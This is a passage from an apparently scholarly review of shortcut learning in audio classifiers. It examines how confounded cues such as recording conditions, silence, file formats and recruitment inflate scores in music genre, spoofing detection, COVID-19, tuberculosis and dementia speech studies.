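The first-order scattering system in the 2016 study provides the four scores needed for an example. Its mean recall was 79.20% on the random split, 54.96% on the split without shared artists or faulty excerpts, 31.60% on the random split with the low frequencies reduced, and 22.42% with both changes. This gives

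Δ_A = (79.20 − 54.96) + (79.20 − 31.60) = 24.24 + 47.60 = 71.84,

Δ_R = 79.20 − 22.42 = 56.78.

The real variation is 15.06 points smaller than the accumulated variation, so the effects overlap. The systems that scored 79.20 and 54.96 were trained on different recordings, a flaw that the 2019 procedure removes.

The 2019 experiment, which doesn't have this flaw, also found that the two effects tended to overlap for scattering features. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues consider this reasonable because excerpts by the same artist probably have similar recording conditions. For the other features the difference was around zero, since filtering had almost no effect on them.

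Some of the overlap may be a matter of arithmetic, however. Suppose that two unrelated cues each reduce a score in proportion, as the artist cue seems to do. In the example, separating the artists leaves 69.4% of the score and reducing the low frequencies leaves 39.9%. Applying both reductions in turn would give

79.20 × 0.694 × 0.399 ≈ 21.9,

which is very close to the observed 22.42. Two proportional reductions always add up to less than the sum of the separate drops, so Δ_R will be smaller than Δ_A even if the cues have nothing to do with each other. A researcher who wants to show that two cues share information would have to compare the combined score with this product as well as with the sum.

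### One speaker verifier, several sets of trials

Giving one trained system several tests also works for speaker verification. Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, tested a single system on VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity speech from YouTube. In each trial, the system decides whether two recordings have the same speaker. If both recordings of a speaker come from the same video, a system can succeed by matching the room and microphone. If the speakers differ, a difference in gender makes the decision easier.

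The same system's equal error rate varied by a factor of 24 depending on how the speaker pairs were chosen. It was 0.11% when same-speaker pairs came from the same video and different-speaker pairs differed in gender and country. Taking the same-speaker pairs from different videos raised it to 0.69%. It rose to 2.63% when the different-speaker pairs also shared gender and country.

Sahidullah and colleagues acknowledge that a bank may not care whether its system rejects an impostor because of the voice or the phone. But they argue that research needs the harder trials, because findings about comparing voices should also hold where cues such as the phone are missing.

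### Planting a cue

In a real collection, researchers don't know which cues are present or how strongly they predict the label. They can avoid this problem by adding a cue of their own. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, did this with the artificial speech in ASVspoof 2019. They altered the recordings in five ways, one at a time:

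- MP3 compression at a random quality between 16 and 256 kilobits per second, followed by decoding;
- white noise at a random level, between 0 and 30 decibels quieter than the recording;
- adjustment to a random loudness within a range of 18 decibels;
- replacement of some of the non-speech parts with exact zeros;
- μ-law encoding, a telephone standard that stores each sample less precisely.

None of these changes affects whether a person or a machine produced the speech. The researchers applied each change to one class (genuine or spoofed speech) in the training data and one class in the test data, which gives four combinations. The changed class is the same in training and test in two of these combinations, and different in the other two. If a detector ignores the change, its error rate should be about the same in all four.

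The detectors were a Gaussian mixture model, a simple statistical classifier, and two neural networks. The two networks have identical published error rates in every condition, although their other results differ, so at least one column is probably a mistake. The later paper by Sahidullah and colleagues includes the same results for the mixture model and adds results for AASIST, one of the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. This version of AASIST was trained with RawBoost, which adds random distortion and noise to the training recordings. The table gives EERs in percent, as the range over the two combinations of each kind.

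| Planted alteration | Mixture model, same class marked | Mixture model, opposite class marked | AASIST with RawBoost, same class marked | AASIST with RawBoost, opposite class marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.00 | 97.85–99.99 | 0.52–0.88 | 35.96–36.03 |
| White noise | 0.00–0.01 | 99.98–99.99 | 0.01–0.22 | 99.82–99.95 |
| Loudness | 7.61–7.83 | 8.44–9.00 | 1.32–2.20 | 7.79–9.88 |
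| Zeros in non-speech | 0.57–2.40 | 81.67–90.53 | 0.56–1.33 | 1.90–27.06 |
| μ-law encoding | 0.38–0.41 | 78.79–82.02 | 1.62–1.98 | 1.64–2.26 |

On unaltered data, the mixture model had an EER of 7.92%. It made almost no errors when noise marked the same class in training and test, and got nearly every recording wrong when noise marked the opposite class in the test data. A detector with an EER near 100% still separates the two classes almost perfectly, but with the labels reversed, so it is not guessing.

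The neural network was almost unaffected by μ-law encoding and only partly affected by MP3 compression, but it relied on noise as much as the mixture model did. RawBoost adds noise to the training recordings, so training with noise did not prevent the network from using it as a cue when it occurred in only one class.

Adjusting the loudness had little effect, at least on the mixture model, but detectors might still use loudness if it marked the class reliably. In this test it would have been a poor guide to the class, because the researchers chose each recording's new level at random from a wide range, so an adjusted recording could be about as loud as an unadjusted one.

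### From error rates to scores

An error rate doesn't show whether a planted cue raised the scores of one class or lowered those of the other. Shim and colleagues therefore modelled each detector's score for each recording as

score = μ + *d* × *class* + β_bon × Δ_bon + β_spf × Δ_spf + ε.

Here *class* is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for spoofed speech, μ is a baseline, and *d* is the gap between the two classes' average scores without the cue. Δ_bon is 0 if the test recording had the same treatment as the genuine training recordings and 1 if it had a different one. Δ_spf is the same indicator for the spoofed training recordings, and ε is the residual. The two β coefficients differ only in sign, so a single number, β*, measures the cue's strength. The gap between the average scores is *d* + 2β* when the cue marks the same class in training and test, and *d* − 2β* when it marks the opposite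 class.

For the mixture model and MP3 compression, *d* was 0.287 and β* was 0.513, in standard deviations of the scores, so the gap was 1.31 in one case and −0.74 in the other. A negative gap means that spoofed recordings scored higher on average than genuine ones. For loudness, β* was only 0.002, and the gap was about 0.8 either way.

The regression measures the cue's effect so that it can be compared with the effect of the detector's other evidence. In the MP3 experiment, the planted cue contributed 1.03 to the gap, over three times as much as everything else combined. The regression is a rough summary, though, and it left much of the variation in the scores unexplained.

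Sahidullah and colleagues also used regression to look for cues in the unaltered data. They trained a small classifier to predict the label from one suspected property, such as the share of non-speech in the recording, and included its output in the regression. The share of non-speech had a much larger coefficient than the noise level, in line with the research on silence. If a system simply relied on silence, its scores should rise as the silence becomes more typical of genuine speech. Scores did rise for genuine speech, but they fell for spoofed speech. The regression gives each attack its own average score, which may have absorbed part of the effect.

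### What planting leaves open

A detector that follows a planted cue can use that cue, but this isn't evidence that it used one in the original data. Nobody has shown that MP3 compression marks one of the classes in ASVspoof 2019. The planted cues were also stronger than most real ones, since every recording in one class was altered and none in the other. Sahidullah and colleagues varied the proportion of altered recordings in the test data but altered all or none of a class's recordings in the training data, so their experiments don't show how weak a cue can be before a detector stops learning it.

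Their journal paper also includes conditions that alter only the test data, and these reveal more about the original collection. Zeroing the non-speech parts of the genuine test recordings raised the mixture model's EER from 7.92% to 87.18%. Doing the same to the spoofed recordings lowered it to 1.82%. The mixture model evidently treated blank pauses as a sign of fake speech, although its training data contained no planted cue. AASIST with RawBoost had EERs of 1.82% and 1.56% under the same two alterations, so it apparently did not.

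This still does not prove that the training data contained such a cue. Compressing only the genuine test recordings also raised the mixture model's EER, to 61.26%, and compressing only the spoofed ones lowered it to 4.01%. The model may give lower scores to any sound that differs from the genuine speech it learned from. A researcher would also have to check whether blank pauses were more common among the spoofed training recordings to tell these explanations apart.

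### Shortcut or unfamiliar conditions?

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) combine these two checks in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*. They distinguish three kinds of property in a recording: traces of speech synthesis itself, which a detector should use; traces of how developers happened to process their output, such as trimmed silence; and traces of telephone lines and file compression, which have nothing to do with whether the speech is fake. By their definition, a detector has a shortcut if a processing quirk predicts the label in its training data and the detector's internal representation depends on that quirk.

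One study measured how differently 11 properties were distributed in genuine and spoofed speech, without planting anything in the training data. Properties related to non-speech separated the classes well in ASVspoof 2019, less well in the 2021 data and hardly at all in the evaluation part of ASVspoof 5, where the organisers had trimmed non-speech and normalised the energy. The training part of ASVspoof 5 still had the difference, so a detector trained on it can still learn the silence cue, although the cue no longer helps on the official test.

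The detectors all combined the pretrained speech model XLS-R with a smaller classifier. Rubio and colleagues then altered the test recordings, for example by adding four seconds of silence or noise, filtering out a frequency band or changing the volume, and measured the relative increase in detection cost. This cost is a weighted combination of the two kinds of error, calculated at a threshold they had fixed on the unaltered recordings.

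Adding four seconds of silence to the start of spoofed recordings increased the cost by a factor of about 65 for a detector trained with RawBoost on the 2019 data. For a detector whose training included trimming the non-speech, the same change increased it by only 49%. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the first detector relied on non-speech and the second did not.

The ratio exaggerates the difference, because the RawBoost detector had a cost of only 0.004 on the unaltered recordings, while the other detector had 0.203. After the change, the RawBoost detector, which supposedly relied on silence, was still slightly better, at roughly 0.26 against 0.30. It was clearly worse only when the researchers added silence to both classes, at about 0.26 against 0.18. The detectors also work on only about four seconds of audio, so four seconds of padding may have pushed some of the speech out of the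 input, which would increase the cost even for a detector that didn't rely on silence.

The comparison with telephone compression is more convincing. On the 2021 data, GSM mobile phone compression raised the cost by 81% for the RawBoost detector and 68% for the other. Rubio and colleagues take a similar loss across detectors as a sign of unfamiliar conditions, and a loss concentrated in some detectors as a sign of a shortcut.

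This rule still requires a judgement about which properties count as evidence. For some detectors, removing everything below 2 kHz from both classes increased the cost more than any other change, in one case by a factor of 72. Rubio and colleagues attribute this to the loss of real traces of synthesis rather than to a shortcut. They may well be right, but the increase alone is not enough to confirm it.

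### Music with known rules

The removal experiments all started with a suspected cue, and none would have revealed the sound below 20 Hz if nobody had thought to look there. Planting a cue doesn't require suspecting one first, but the real collection it is added to may contain other, unknown cues. A researcher can avoid both problems by generating all the music.

Sturm and Nick Collins proposed such a task, the Kiki-Bouba Challenge, in 2014. The name comes from a psychology experiment in which most people match the made-up word "kiki" to a spiky shape and "bouba" to a rounded one. Programs compose music in two invented styles with these names. They can produce as many recordings as a researcher wants, every label is correct by construction, and anyone can read the code to see what distinguishes the styles. With a real genre collection, researchers have to argue about what makes a song blues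 before they can call a cue irrelevant.

According to Sturm and Flexer's *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023), this proposal was made because many music research problems are poorly defined. It begins with simpler, synthetic versions that are clearly defined. However, a system could learn the rules of both invented styles and still be a horse when it classifies real music. The challenge is more useful for testing methods of finding irrelevant cues, since such a method should work at least where the researcher knows the answer.

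### Four kinds of validity

Sturm and Flexer use the word "validity" for the truth of a conclusion that someone draws from evidence. A score is therefore neither valid nor invalid in itself. They apply four kinds of validity, from a standard book on experiments by William Shadish and colleagues, to music research:

- statistical conclusion validity, which concerns whether two things really vary together, such as the choice of method and the score;
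- internal validity, which concerns whether one of them caused the other;
- construct validity, which concerns whether the experiment measured what the researcher says it measured, such as the ability to recognise genre;
- external validity, which concerns whether the conclusion also holds for other recordings, people or settings.

A horse's score can have excellent statistical conclusion validity. To illustrate this kind of validity, Sturm and Flexer trained seven simple classifiers on 488 recordings from BALLROOM and tested them on the other 210. Accuracy ranged from 66% to 72%, compared with 12% to 16% for three ways of guessing. We can safely conclude that the classifiers were not guessing, but that conclusion would hold even if they had measured only tempo.

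The results are less reliable for deciding which method is best. The two classifiers based on Gaussian distributions had higher average recall than the five that copy the labels of similar training recordings. But when Sturm and Flexer repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits, the best Gaussian classifier beat the best of the others in only about three in five. The 2019 procedure uses 40 training sets, which reduces the risk that a cue's measured effect depends on one particular choice of training data.

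Confounded cues threaten internal and construct validity. Sturm and Flexer say the 2019 procedure addresses construct validity because it tests whether a score depends on something other than the ability it is supposed to measure. Testing a system on newly collected data checks external validity. BALLROOM is convenient for this test because other researchers made an extended version from the same website about ten years later.

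## Do cough classifiers hear COVID-19 or the way participants were recruited?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups tried to detect the infection from the sound of a cough, a breath or a spoken sentence. Such a test would have needed only a phone and might have found infected people who had no symptoms. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field up to July 2022 and counted 93 papers that reported evidence that the infection could be detected this way. Of these, 75 reported an AUC or F1 score above 0.75, and 44 reported one above 0.90.

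A highly cited 2020 paper by Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana used only cough recordings. According to a table compiled by Coppock and colleagues, its data came from 30,000 volunteers, 2,660 of them positive, and it reported 99% accuracy. The data are private, and the table lists the source of the labels as "no test required". Several public collections also relied at least partly on self-reports. A classifier trained on such data can at best learn to recognise people who say they have COVID-19.

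### The UK study

After the first claims appeared, the UK Health Security Agency collected a much larger set of recordings to check them independently. Budd, Baker and colleagues (2022) describe the collection in *A large-scale and PCR-referenced vocal audio dataset for COVID-19*. Adults in England who had just taken a coronavirus test were invited to a website, where they answered questions about their symptoms and made four recordings on their own phone or computer. They read out the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea", breathed out sharply three times, coughed once, and coughed three times in a row. The agency then linked the recordings to the test results.

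The agency recruited participants by two main routes between March 2021 and March 2022. REACT-1, a survey that sent swabs to a random sample of people registered with the National Health Service to estimate how common the infection was, supplied 44,565 participants, most of them uninfected. Test and Trace, the public testing service, supplied 28,434, most of them infected. People used Test and Trace because they had symptoms, had been in contact with a case, or wanted to confirm a positive rapid test. The agency also focused at first on recruiting people with positive results, because a random survey alone would have yielded too few.

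Coppock and colleagues removed 5,157 records with problems such as missing audio, late submissions or results from a laboratory under investigation. This left 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had a positive PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus.

### How recruitment ties symptoms to the label

Budd and colleagues report that 90.73% of the infected participants had respiratory symptoms, compared with 20.89% of the uninfected. COVID-19 causes coughs and sore throats, so some difference is expected, but recruitment made it larger than it is in the population. Coppock and colleagues estimate that about 65% of all infected people have symptoms of some kind, but in their sample the figure was 96%. Infected people without symptoms had little reason to seek a test, so few were in the study.

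The effect on a score is easy to calculate. Suppose a program knows only whether a person reports any symptoms, and answers "infected" if they do. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2,

where sensitivity is the share of infected people with symptoms and specificity is the share of uninfected people without them. In the recruited sample these were 0.96 and 0.73, so the AUC is about 0.85. In a random sample of the population, if 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, it would be (0.65 + 0.80) / 2, or about 0.73. The same yes-or-no question therefore looks much better in the recruited sample, although the disease is the same.

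In the terms of the 2024 survey on shortcuts, the link between symptoms and infection is partly world-induced and partly sampling-induced. Recruitment can also create links unrelated to the illness. For example, if older people were more likely to answer the random survey and younger people were more likely to use the testing service, age would predict infection in the dataset even if the virus infected all ages equally. Coughs and voices vary with age and gender as well as illness.

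### Matching as a test

Coppock and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier. The best was usually a large network that others had pretrained on about two million audio clips. With a random split that kept each participant's recordings together, its AUC was 0.846 on the spoken sentence, in line with earlier studies.

They then built a test set by matching, a method from epidemiology. They grouped participants by recruitment route, ten-year age band, gender and six yes-or-no answers: cough, sore throat, asthma, shortness of breath, a runny or blocked nose, and any symptom. In every group they kept equal numbers of infected and uninfected people. If a group held 12 infected and 30 uninfected women in their forties, recruited through Test and Trace, with a cough and a sore throat, they would keep 12 of each. The matched test set had 907 infected and 907 uninfected participants. A program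 that used only these properties would have an AUC of 0.5 on this set.

The table gives the pretrained network's AUC for each kind of recording. The "standard" split is a separate, harder division of the data whose test set includes regions, ethnic groups and first languages that the researchers left out of the training set.

| Recording | Random split | Standard split, full test set | Standard split, matched test set | Matched training and test sets |
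|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.846 | 0.800 | 0.619 | 0.635 |
| Three coughs | 0.809 | 0.750 | 0.577 | 0.571 |
| One cough | 0.790 | 0.742 | 0.561 | 0.552 |
| Three exhalations | 0.750 | 0.701 | 0.581 | 0.552 |

The study's best-known result is the fall from 0.846 to 0.619, but these scores come from different trained systems, and the first was trained on more than twice as many people. Comparing 0.800 with 0.619 is fairer because both scores come from the same trained system, and the drop is still 18 points. The 0.846 and 0.619 scores are also for recordings of a spoken sentence. For a single cough, the sound that most of the early papers used, the matched score was only 0.561.

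Ordinary tests on new data did not expose the problem. The network's AUC was 0.818 on people who joined after 29 November 2021, slightly better than on the earlier test set. Many of these participants had a different variant of the virus, but they had been recruited through the same two routes. When the researchers matched them too, the AUC fell to 0.621.

### Compared with a list of symptoms

An audio classifier that detects symptoms could still be useful if it did so better than a questionnaire. Coppock and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier on reported symptoms, age, gender, smoking and ethnicity, with no audio. They compared the two on a test set that imitates the general population, with symptoms in 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. The symptom classifier had an AUC of 0.757 and the audio classifier 0.733. A third classifier that used both the symptoms and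 the audio network's output reached 0.787.

They repeated the comparison on recordings from COVID-19 Sounds, an international collection. Han and colleagues, who created it, had roughly balanced age and gender between the infected and uninfected participants, but 84% of the infected had symptoms, compared with 49% of the uninfected. The symptom classifier had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the pretrained network and 0.66 for Han and colleagues' own network. The gap is too wide to dismiss, even though the test set had only 200 people.

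Whether the 3-point gain from adding audio to symptoms is worth having depends on what a wrong answer costs. If π is the share of people who are infected, *R* the number of infections that isolating one infected person prevents, and ε the cost of isolating anyone, measured in the same units, the benefit per person tested is

π(*R* − ε) × sensitivity − (1 − π) × ε × (1 − specificity),

assuming that a missed case does no extra harm. Take the yes-or-no symptom question in the general population, with 2% infected and *R* = 1. If isolation costs 0.02, the question prevents the equivalent of about 9 infections per 1,000 people. If isolation costs 0.2, it does harm equivalent to about 29, because it sends so many healthy people home. Coppock and colleagues calculated the best achievable benefit for several such costs and found that neither the symptom classifier nor the combined one was better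 throughout.

### What the remaining 0.619 may mean

The matched score of 0.619 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.594 to 0.644, which is entirely above chance. The network could be detecting a real effect of the virus on the voice, or a difference between the groups that the matching missed.

There are several candidates for such a difference. The researchers matched participants on whether they had a cough, but not on how bad it was. Budd and colleagues note that many participants, particularly those from Test and Trace, may already have known their result, which could affect their mood, their behaviour or where they recorded. A recording made while isolating in a bedroom sounds different from one made in a kitchen. The survey also did not record the type of device.

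Coppock and colleagues tried two ways to find out how much of the score came from hidden cues. First, they trained a weak classifier, giving it so little information that it struggled even to tell coughing from laughing. They reasoned that such a classifier could not recognise COVID-19, so any case it got right probably contained an irrelevant cue. When they removed these cases from the matched test set, the large network's mean recall fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because two classifiers trained on the same task tend to agree, so removing the cases that one gets right will lower the other's score whatever cue they share. The weak classifier might also have detected a simple but genuine effect, such as a hoarse voice.

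For the second method, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar recording from an uninfected person. One of the simpler classifiers then scored 0.55, down from 0.60. No infected person's voice was left in the test, so they attribute the remaining 0.05 above chance to hidden cues. But hoarseness would also remain after the replacement, because people with other illnesses are hoarse too. The researchers call the results of both methods inconclusive.

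### The case for a real signal

The AUC was low but fairly uniform across matched groups. Coppock and colleagues calculated it separately for the 88 largest groups, and the confidence interval included 0.62 in 84 of them. The scores of infected and uninfected participants differed significantly in 28 groups. A weak effect of the virus on the voice would produce this pattern, but so would a cue present in every group, such as participants knowing their test results.

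A more basic objection is that matching infected and uninfected people on symptoms removes much of the illness's effect on the voice from the comparison. The virus inflames the airways, which causes coughing and hoarseness, and these change the recording. The 0.619 measures how much the recordings add to a short list of yes-or-no answers, which may be much less than the effect of COVID-19 on the voice.

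Coppock and colleagues deliberately removed symptoms as a cue. They argue that a useful sound would have to be one that people cannot notice for themselves, because asking about a cough is easier than inferring it from a recording. This is a good argument against an app that only does what a questionnaire does, but it is less persuasive where nobody can ask, or where people have a reason to hide their symptoms, as a traveller at a border might. Whether the classifier is a horse therefore depends on what it is claimed to detect. It partly works as a detector of people who sound ill, but it scored little better than guessing at detecting COVID-19 in particular once everyone in the comparison sounded about equally ill.

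The matched test also provides little evidence about infected people without symptoms, who were the main reason to want an audio test. They made up only 3.5% of the matched test set, or about 63 people, and the whole collection had fewer than 900.

### Tuberculosis

Research on cough screening has continued with tuberculosis, which made an estimated 10.7 million people ill in 2024. Diagnosis usually requires a laboratory test on sputum, which many clinics in the worst affected countries cannot provide consistently. Early studies of tuberculosis coughs reported AUCs of about 0.95, usually on small private collections. *Tuberculosis Detection from Cough Recordings Using Bag-of-Words Classifiers* (Pavel and Ciocoiu, 2025) reported AUCs of up to 0.84 on larger collections.

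Such figures are hard to compare. Kafentzis and Selisios (2026), in *Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio*, write that studies differ so much in their data and tests that it is unclear whether better scores come from better models. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* adds that developers did many of the evaluations themselves, and that many studies chose their patients and controls separately. Choosing them separately can repeat the problem of the UK study, particularly if the controls are healthy. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence for tuberculosis detection from cough sounds*, a systematic review, lists a Chinese study of 345 people that mixed tuberculosis patients, people with other respiratory diseases and healthy volunteers.

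Other studies avoid this by enrolling only people who might have the disease. *Head-to-head evaluation of host blood biomarkers for point-of-care TB triage* describes the CAGE-TB study in Kampala, which enrolled 767 people who came to one of three clinics with at least two of four tuberculosis symptoms (cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss), or one if they had HIV. Everyone in such a study is ill in some way, so a classifier cannot succeed just by telling sick people from healthy ones. Participants with and without the disease can still differ in how severe their symptoms are and which clinic they attended.

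### Testing tuberculosis classifiers in another country

Enrolling only people with suspected tuberculosis does not ensure that a classifier works elsewhere. The CODA TB DREAM Challenge was a competition to detect tuberculosis in coughs recorded in seven countries. Its best models had AUCs of 0.689 to 0.743 on the competition's own data. Their AUCs were only 0.480 to 0.615 on coughs from patients in Peru, which another team had recorded with a closely matched procedure.

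Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, looked for the reason using the CODA data, the TBscreen collection from Nairobi, and a collection from clinics in Zambia. They put all of a participant's coughs in either the training or the test data. They also balanced the training data by site, device and diagnosis wherever they had the information, so that a model could not predict tuberculosis by recognizing a clinic or phone with many tuberculosis patients. The table gives results for a neural network they trained on coughs from phones in Zambia.

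| Test recordings | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Other participants in Zambia, phones | 0.76 | 0.70–0.80 |
| Zambia, audio recorder | 0.72 | 0.65–0.78 |
| Nairobi, coughs on request | 0.74 | 0.67–0.80 |
| Nairobi, spontaneous coughs | 0.63 | 0.60–0.67 |
| CODA, coughs on request | 0.58 | 0.56–0.60 |

The networks trained on the other two collections did worse, scoring 0.73 and 0.64 on their own data and below 0.6 on data from elsewhere. Simpler classifiers showed the same pattern, which suggests that the choice of model was not the main problem.

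The result of 0.74 in Nairobi is probably the best evidence here that coughs carry some information about tuberculosis, since the network's training data included no patients or equipment from that city. Zhang and colleagues also interpret the external scores, which are often above chance, as a sign of real information. But they did not match participants by age, sex or symptoms, so the network may have detected the coughs of older men, for example, if older men were more likely to have the disease in both places.

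Zhang and colleagues also tested a simple model that used only nine facts about each patient, including age, sex, smoking, HIV status, fever and weight loss. Its AUC in Zambia was 0.75, almost the same as the audio network's. It scored lower in Nairobi (0.65) and on CODA (0.66), but its performance varied less than the audio network's. The researchers conclude that differences between patients explain only part of the audio models' failure and that differences in how people made the recordings are more likely to be the main cause.

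### Clinics, countries and phones

The CODA data show how a model's prediction can depend on the participant's country. Both the share of participants with tuberculosis and the phones used varied between countries. Zhang and colleagues closely copied the best model from the competition, whose training data had equal numbers of coughs with and without tuberculosis but were not balanced between countries. They then plotted the model's average prediction for each country against the share of participants there with tuberculosis.

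Among people without tuberculosis, the average predicted probability of having the disease was about 12 points higher in a country whose tuberculosis rate was 10 points higher (a slope of 1.20). The country's rate accounted for 95% of the variation in these averages. Among people with the disease, the slope was similar, at 1.30. With a single cut-off for all countries, such a model would label almost everyone in a high-rate country as ill and almost everyone in a low-rate country as healthy. Each slope was estimated from at most seven countries, so the exact values are uncertain, but both are clearly positive.

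Both slopes fell to 0.33 with a second model, for which the researchers balanced the training data by country as well as diagnosis, removed sound above 8 kHz, cut the recordings down to the cough itself and used a different network. Because they made all these changes at once, it is impossible to tell which helped most.

The Zambian clinics had recorded many participants on several devices at the same time, so Zhang and colleagues could vary the device while keeping the cough the same. Networks trained on one of three phones scored 0.675, 0.655 and 0.725 on coughs from the audio recorder. Training on all three phones gave 0.732, nearly 0.05 above the single-phone average but only slightly above the best phone. The advantage over single phones remained when the number of training coughs was the same.

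The same people coughed into all the devices in this experiment, so the device could hardly have predicted who was ill. The losses therefore come from unfamiliar equipment and are not evidence of a shortcut. Rubio and colleagues draw the same distinction for spoofing detectors. In CODA, phones differed between countries, so the same sensitivity to equipment could let a network recognise the country.

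Another approach is to count coughs rather than judge their sound. In *Evaluating smartphone-based cough frequency monitoring for tuberculosis screening and triage in Uganda*, Biché, Kayondo and colleagues (2026) used a phone app to count people's coughs for 48 hours and compared the counts with laboratory results. They used a phone because the usual screening question relies on people's own judgement of how much they cough, which is a reason to doubt that asking is always good enough. Counting should also depend less on the microphone's tone, though a phone in another room will still miss coughs.

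## Do voice tests for dementia, Parkinson's disease and depression hear the illness or the room?

People with Alzheimer's disease pause to search for words, Parkinson's disease stiffens the muscles that produce speech, and depression can flatten intonation and change word choice. Many researchers have therefore trained classifiers to recognise these illnesses from a short recording of speech. They usually rely on a few small collections of recordings, and in some of these, patients and healthy volunteers were recorded under different conditions.

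To check whether such a difference reveals the diagnosis, researchers can train a classifier on only the parts of each recording in which nobody is talking, then test it on the silent parts of other people's recordings. If it still predicts the diagnosis, it is probably using something other than speech, such as the sound of the room. A high score shows that the cue is available, but not how much a classifier trained on whole recordings relies on it.

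### The Pitt corpus

The Pitt corpus, which dates from the 1980s, is the most widely used collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from English speech. In it, patients and healthy older people describe the "Cookie Theft" drawing from a standard test of language disorders.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, used these recordings to fine-tune wav2vec 2.0, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech. They took one recording per person, from at most 168 patients and 99 healthy people, and used the times in the transcripts to locate the silences. They compared the results with those from ADReSS and ADReSSo, two smaller selections from the same corpus. The organisers of two research competitions had balanced these for age and sex, reduced the noise and evened out the volume. Liu and colleagues also used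 a Mandarin collection from a Shanghai hospital, where participants described the same picture.

The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Whole recordings | Participant's speech only | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, after noise reduction | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| ADReSS | 80.7 | not tested | 56.7 |
| ADReSSo | 77.7 | not tested | 61.3 |
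| Mandarin | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |

Given only the silent parts of the original Pitt recordings, the network classified 99% of the people correctly. Liu and colleagues then reduced the steady background noise and set every recording to the same peak volume, and the accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%. Always answering "Alzheimer's" would score about the same, since roughly 63% of the participants were patients. The same processing hardly changed the Mandarin results, so it probably did little damage to the speech. The fall from 97.2% to 82.0% on whole Pitt recordings is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much the noise had raised accuracy.

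In another experiment, the researchers trained the network on the participants' speech and tested it on the interviewers' speech from the same recordings. It correctly predicted the participant's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin collection. This is weaker evidence than the result from silence, because interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia.

Even simple classifiers that used standard acoustic measurements of the silence were right 80% to 88% of the time on Pitt. On the Mandarin collection they were right 49% to 56% of the time.

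These results make much of the earlier research hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues cite a study that reported 94.2% on the original Pitt recordings, while systems that used only the audio of the competition data scored between 73% and 79%. Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* that DementiaBank, which distributes the corpus, offers both the original recordings and a noise-reduced version. Studies often don't say which they used.

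### A smaller effect in the competition data

*The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) reports the same test on the training part of ADReSSo, with 81 patients and 77 controls. The researchers found the silence with voice activity detection and trained small neural networks on two kinds of feature, a compact description of the spectrum and the output of wav2vec 2.0. They repeated each experiment 50 times with random divisions of the data. The best average AUC on silence was 0.66, clearly better than guessing but far below the almost perfect separation that Liu and colleagues found.

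The noise reduction in ADReSSo can't fully explain why the two groups' results were so different, because both groups tested original recordings from the same corpus. When the researchers also tested the original recordings, which they obtained from the organisers, the AUC for silence was close to chance.

The likeliest reason is how they prepared the features. For each recording, the researchers in the ADReSSo study replaced every feature value *x* by

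*z* = (*x* − *m*) / *s*,

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of that feature over the stretches of that recording they were using. A steady hum shifts a feature by about the same amount at every moment, so subtracting the mean removes most of its effect. Liu and colleagues did not describe a comparable step for the features in their first experiments.

They also fine-tuned the whole network, whereas the ADReSSo researchers left theirs unchanged. This probably matters less, because Liu's simple classifiers did well without fine-tuning. The choice of participants may also matter, since the ADReSSo selection is smaller and balanced for age and sex. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

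The ADReSSo researchers traced part of the remaining cue to file compression. By their description of the data, 16 of the controls' files had a constant bit rate, and every other file had a variable one. (A later passage swaps the two modes, but in both versions one mode occurs only among the controls.) A classifier that recognised just those 16 files and guessed at the rest would have an AUC of

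0.5 + 0.5 × 16/77 ≈ 0.60,

which would account for most of the advantage over guessing. The explanation has a gap, however. The researchers say that frequencies between 14 and 16 kHz reliably reveal the bit rate mode, but they had reduced all the recordings to 16,000 samples a second, which removes everything above 8 kHz. The classifier must have found traces of the compression lower down, or used something else.

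File formats were an even stronger cue in a second collection, from Chile. Clinicians had recorded 16 of 21 patients at a low sampling rate, but only 2 of 18 controls. Predicting the diagnosis from the sampling rate alone would give an AUC of about 0.83. The researchers converted all the recordings to the lowest rate, but the classifiers still reached an AUC of 0.75 on silence. The result was similar when annotators marked the silences by hand, so leftover speech doesn't explain the score. Adjusting the loudness and then reducing the noise brought it close to chance.

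A score close to chance on silence does not prove that a collection is safe. The researchers warn that a difference in recording conditions may be easier to detect in speech than in silence. An echo, for instance, is audible only when there is a sound to reflect. They therefore recommend that studies of such collections use only transcripts and other features annotated by hand.

### Whether the Pitt recordings also teach something about the illness

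Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a classifier can learn more than the sound of the room from the original Pitt recordings. They trained classifiers on the original corpus and on four selections or processed versions of it, then tested them on the Lu corpus, a separate set of recordings of 56 people, 27 of them patients, describing the same picture. The classifier trained on the original Pitt recordings had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two groups), at 0.745. Classifiers trained on the cleaned versions mostly did worse. Applying the same noise reduction program to the training and test recordings helped, but the results with all five programs stayed below those for unprocessed audio.

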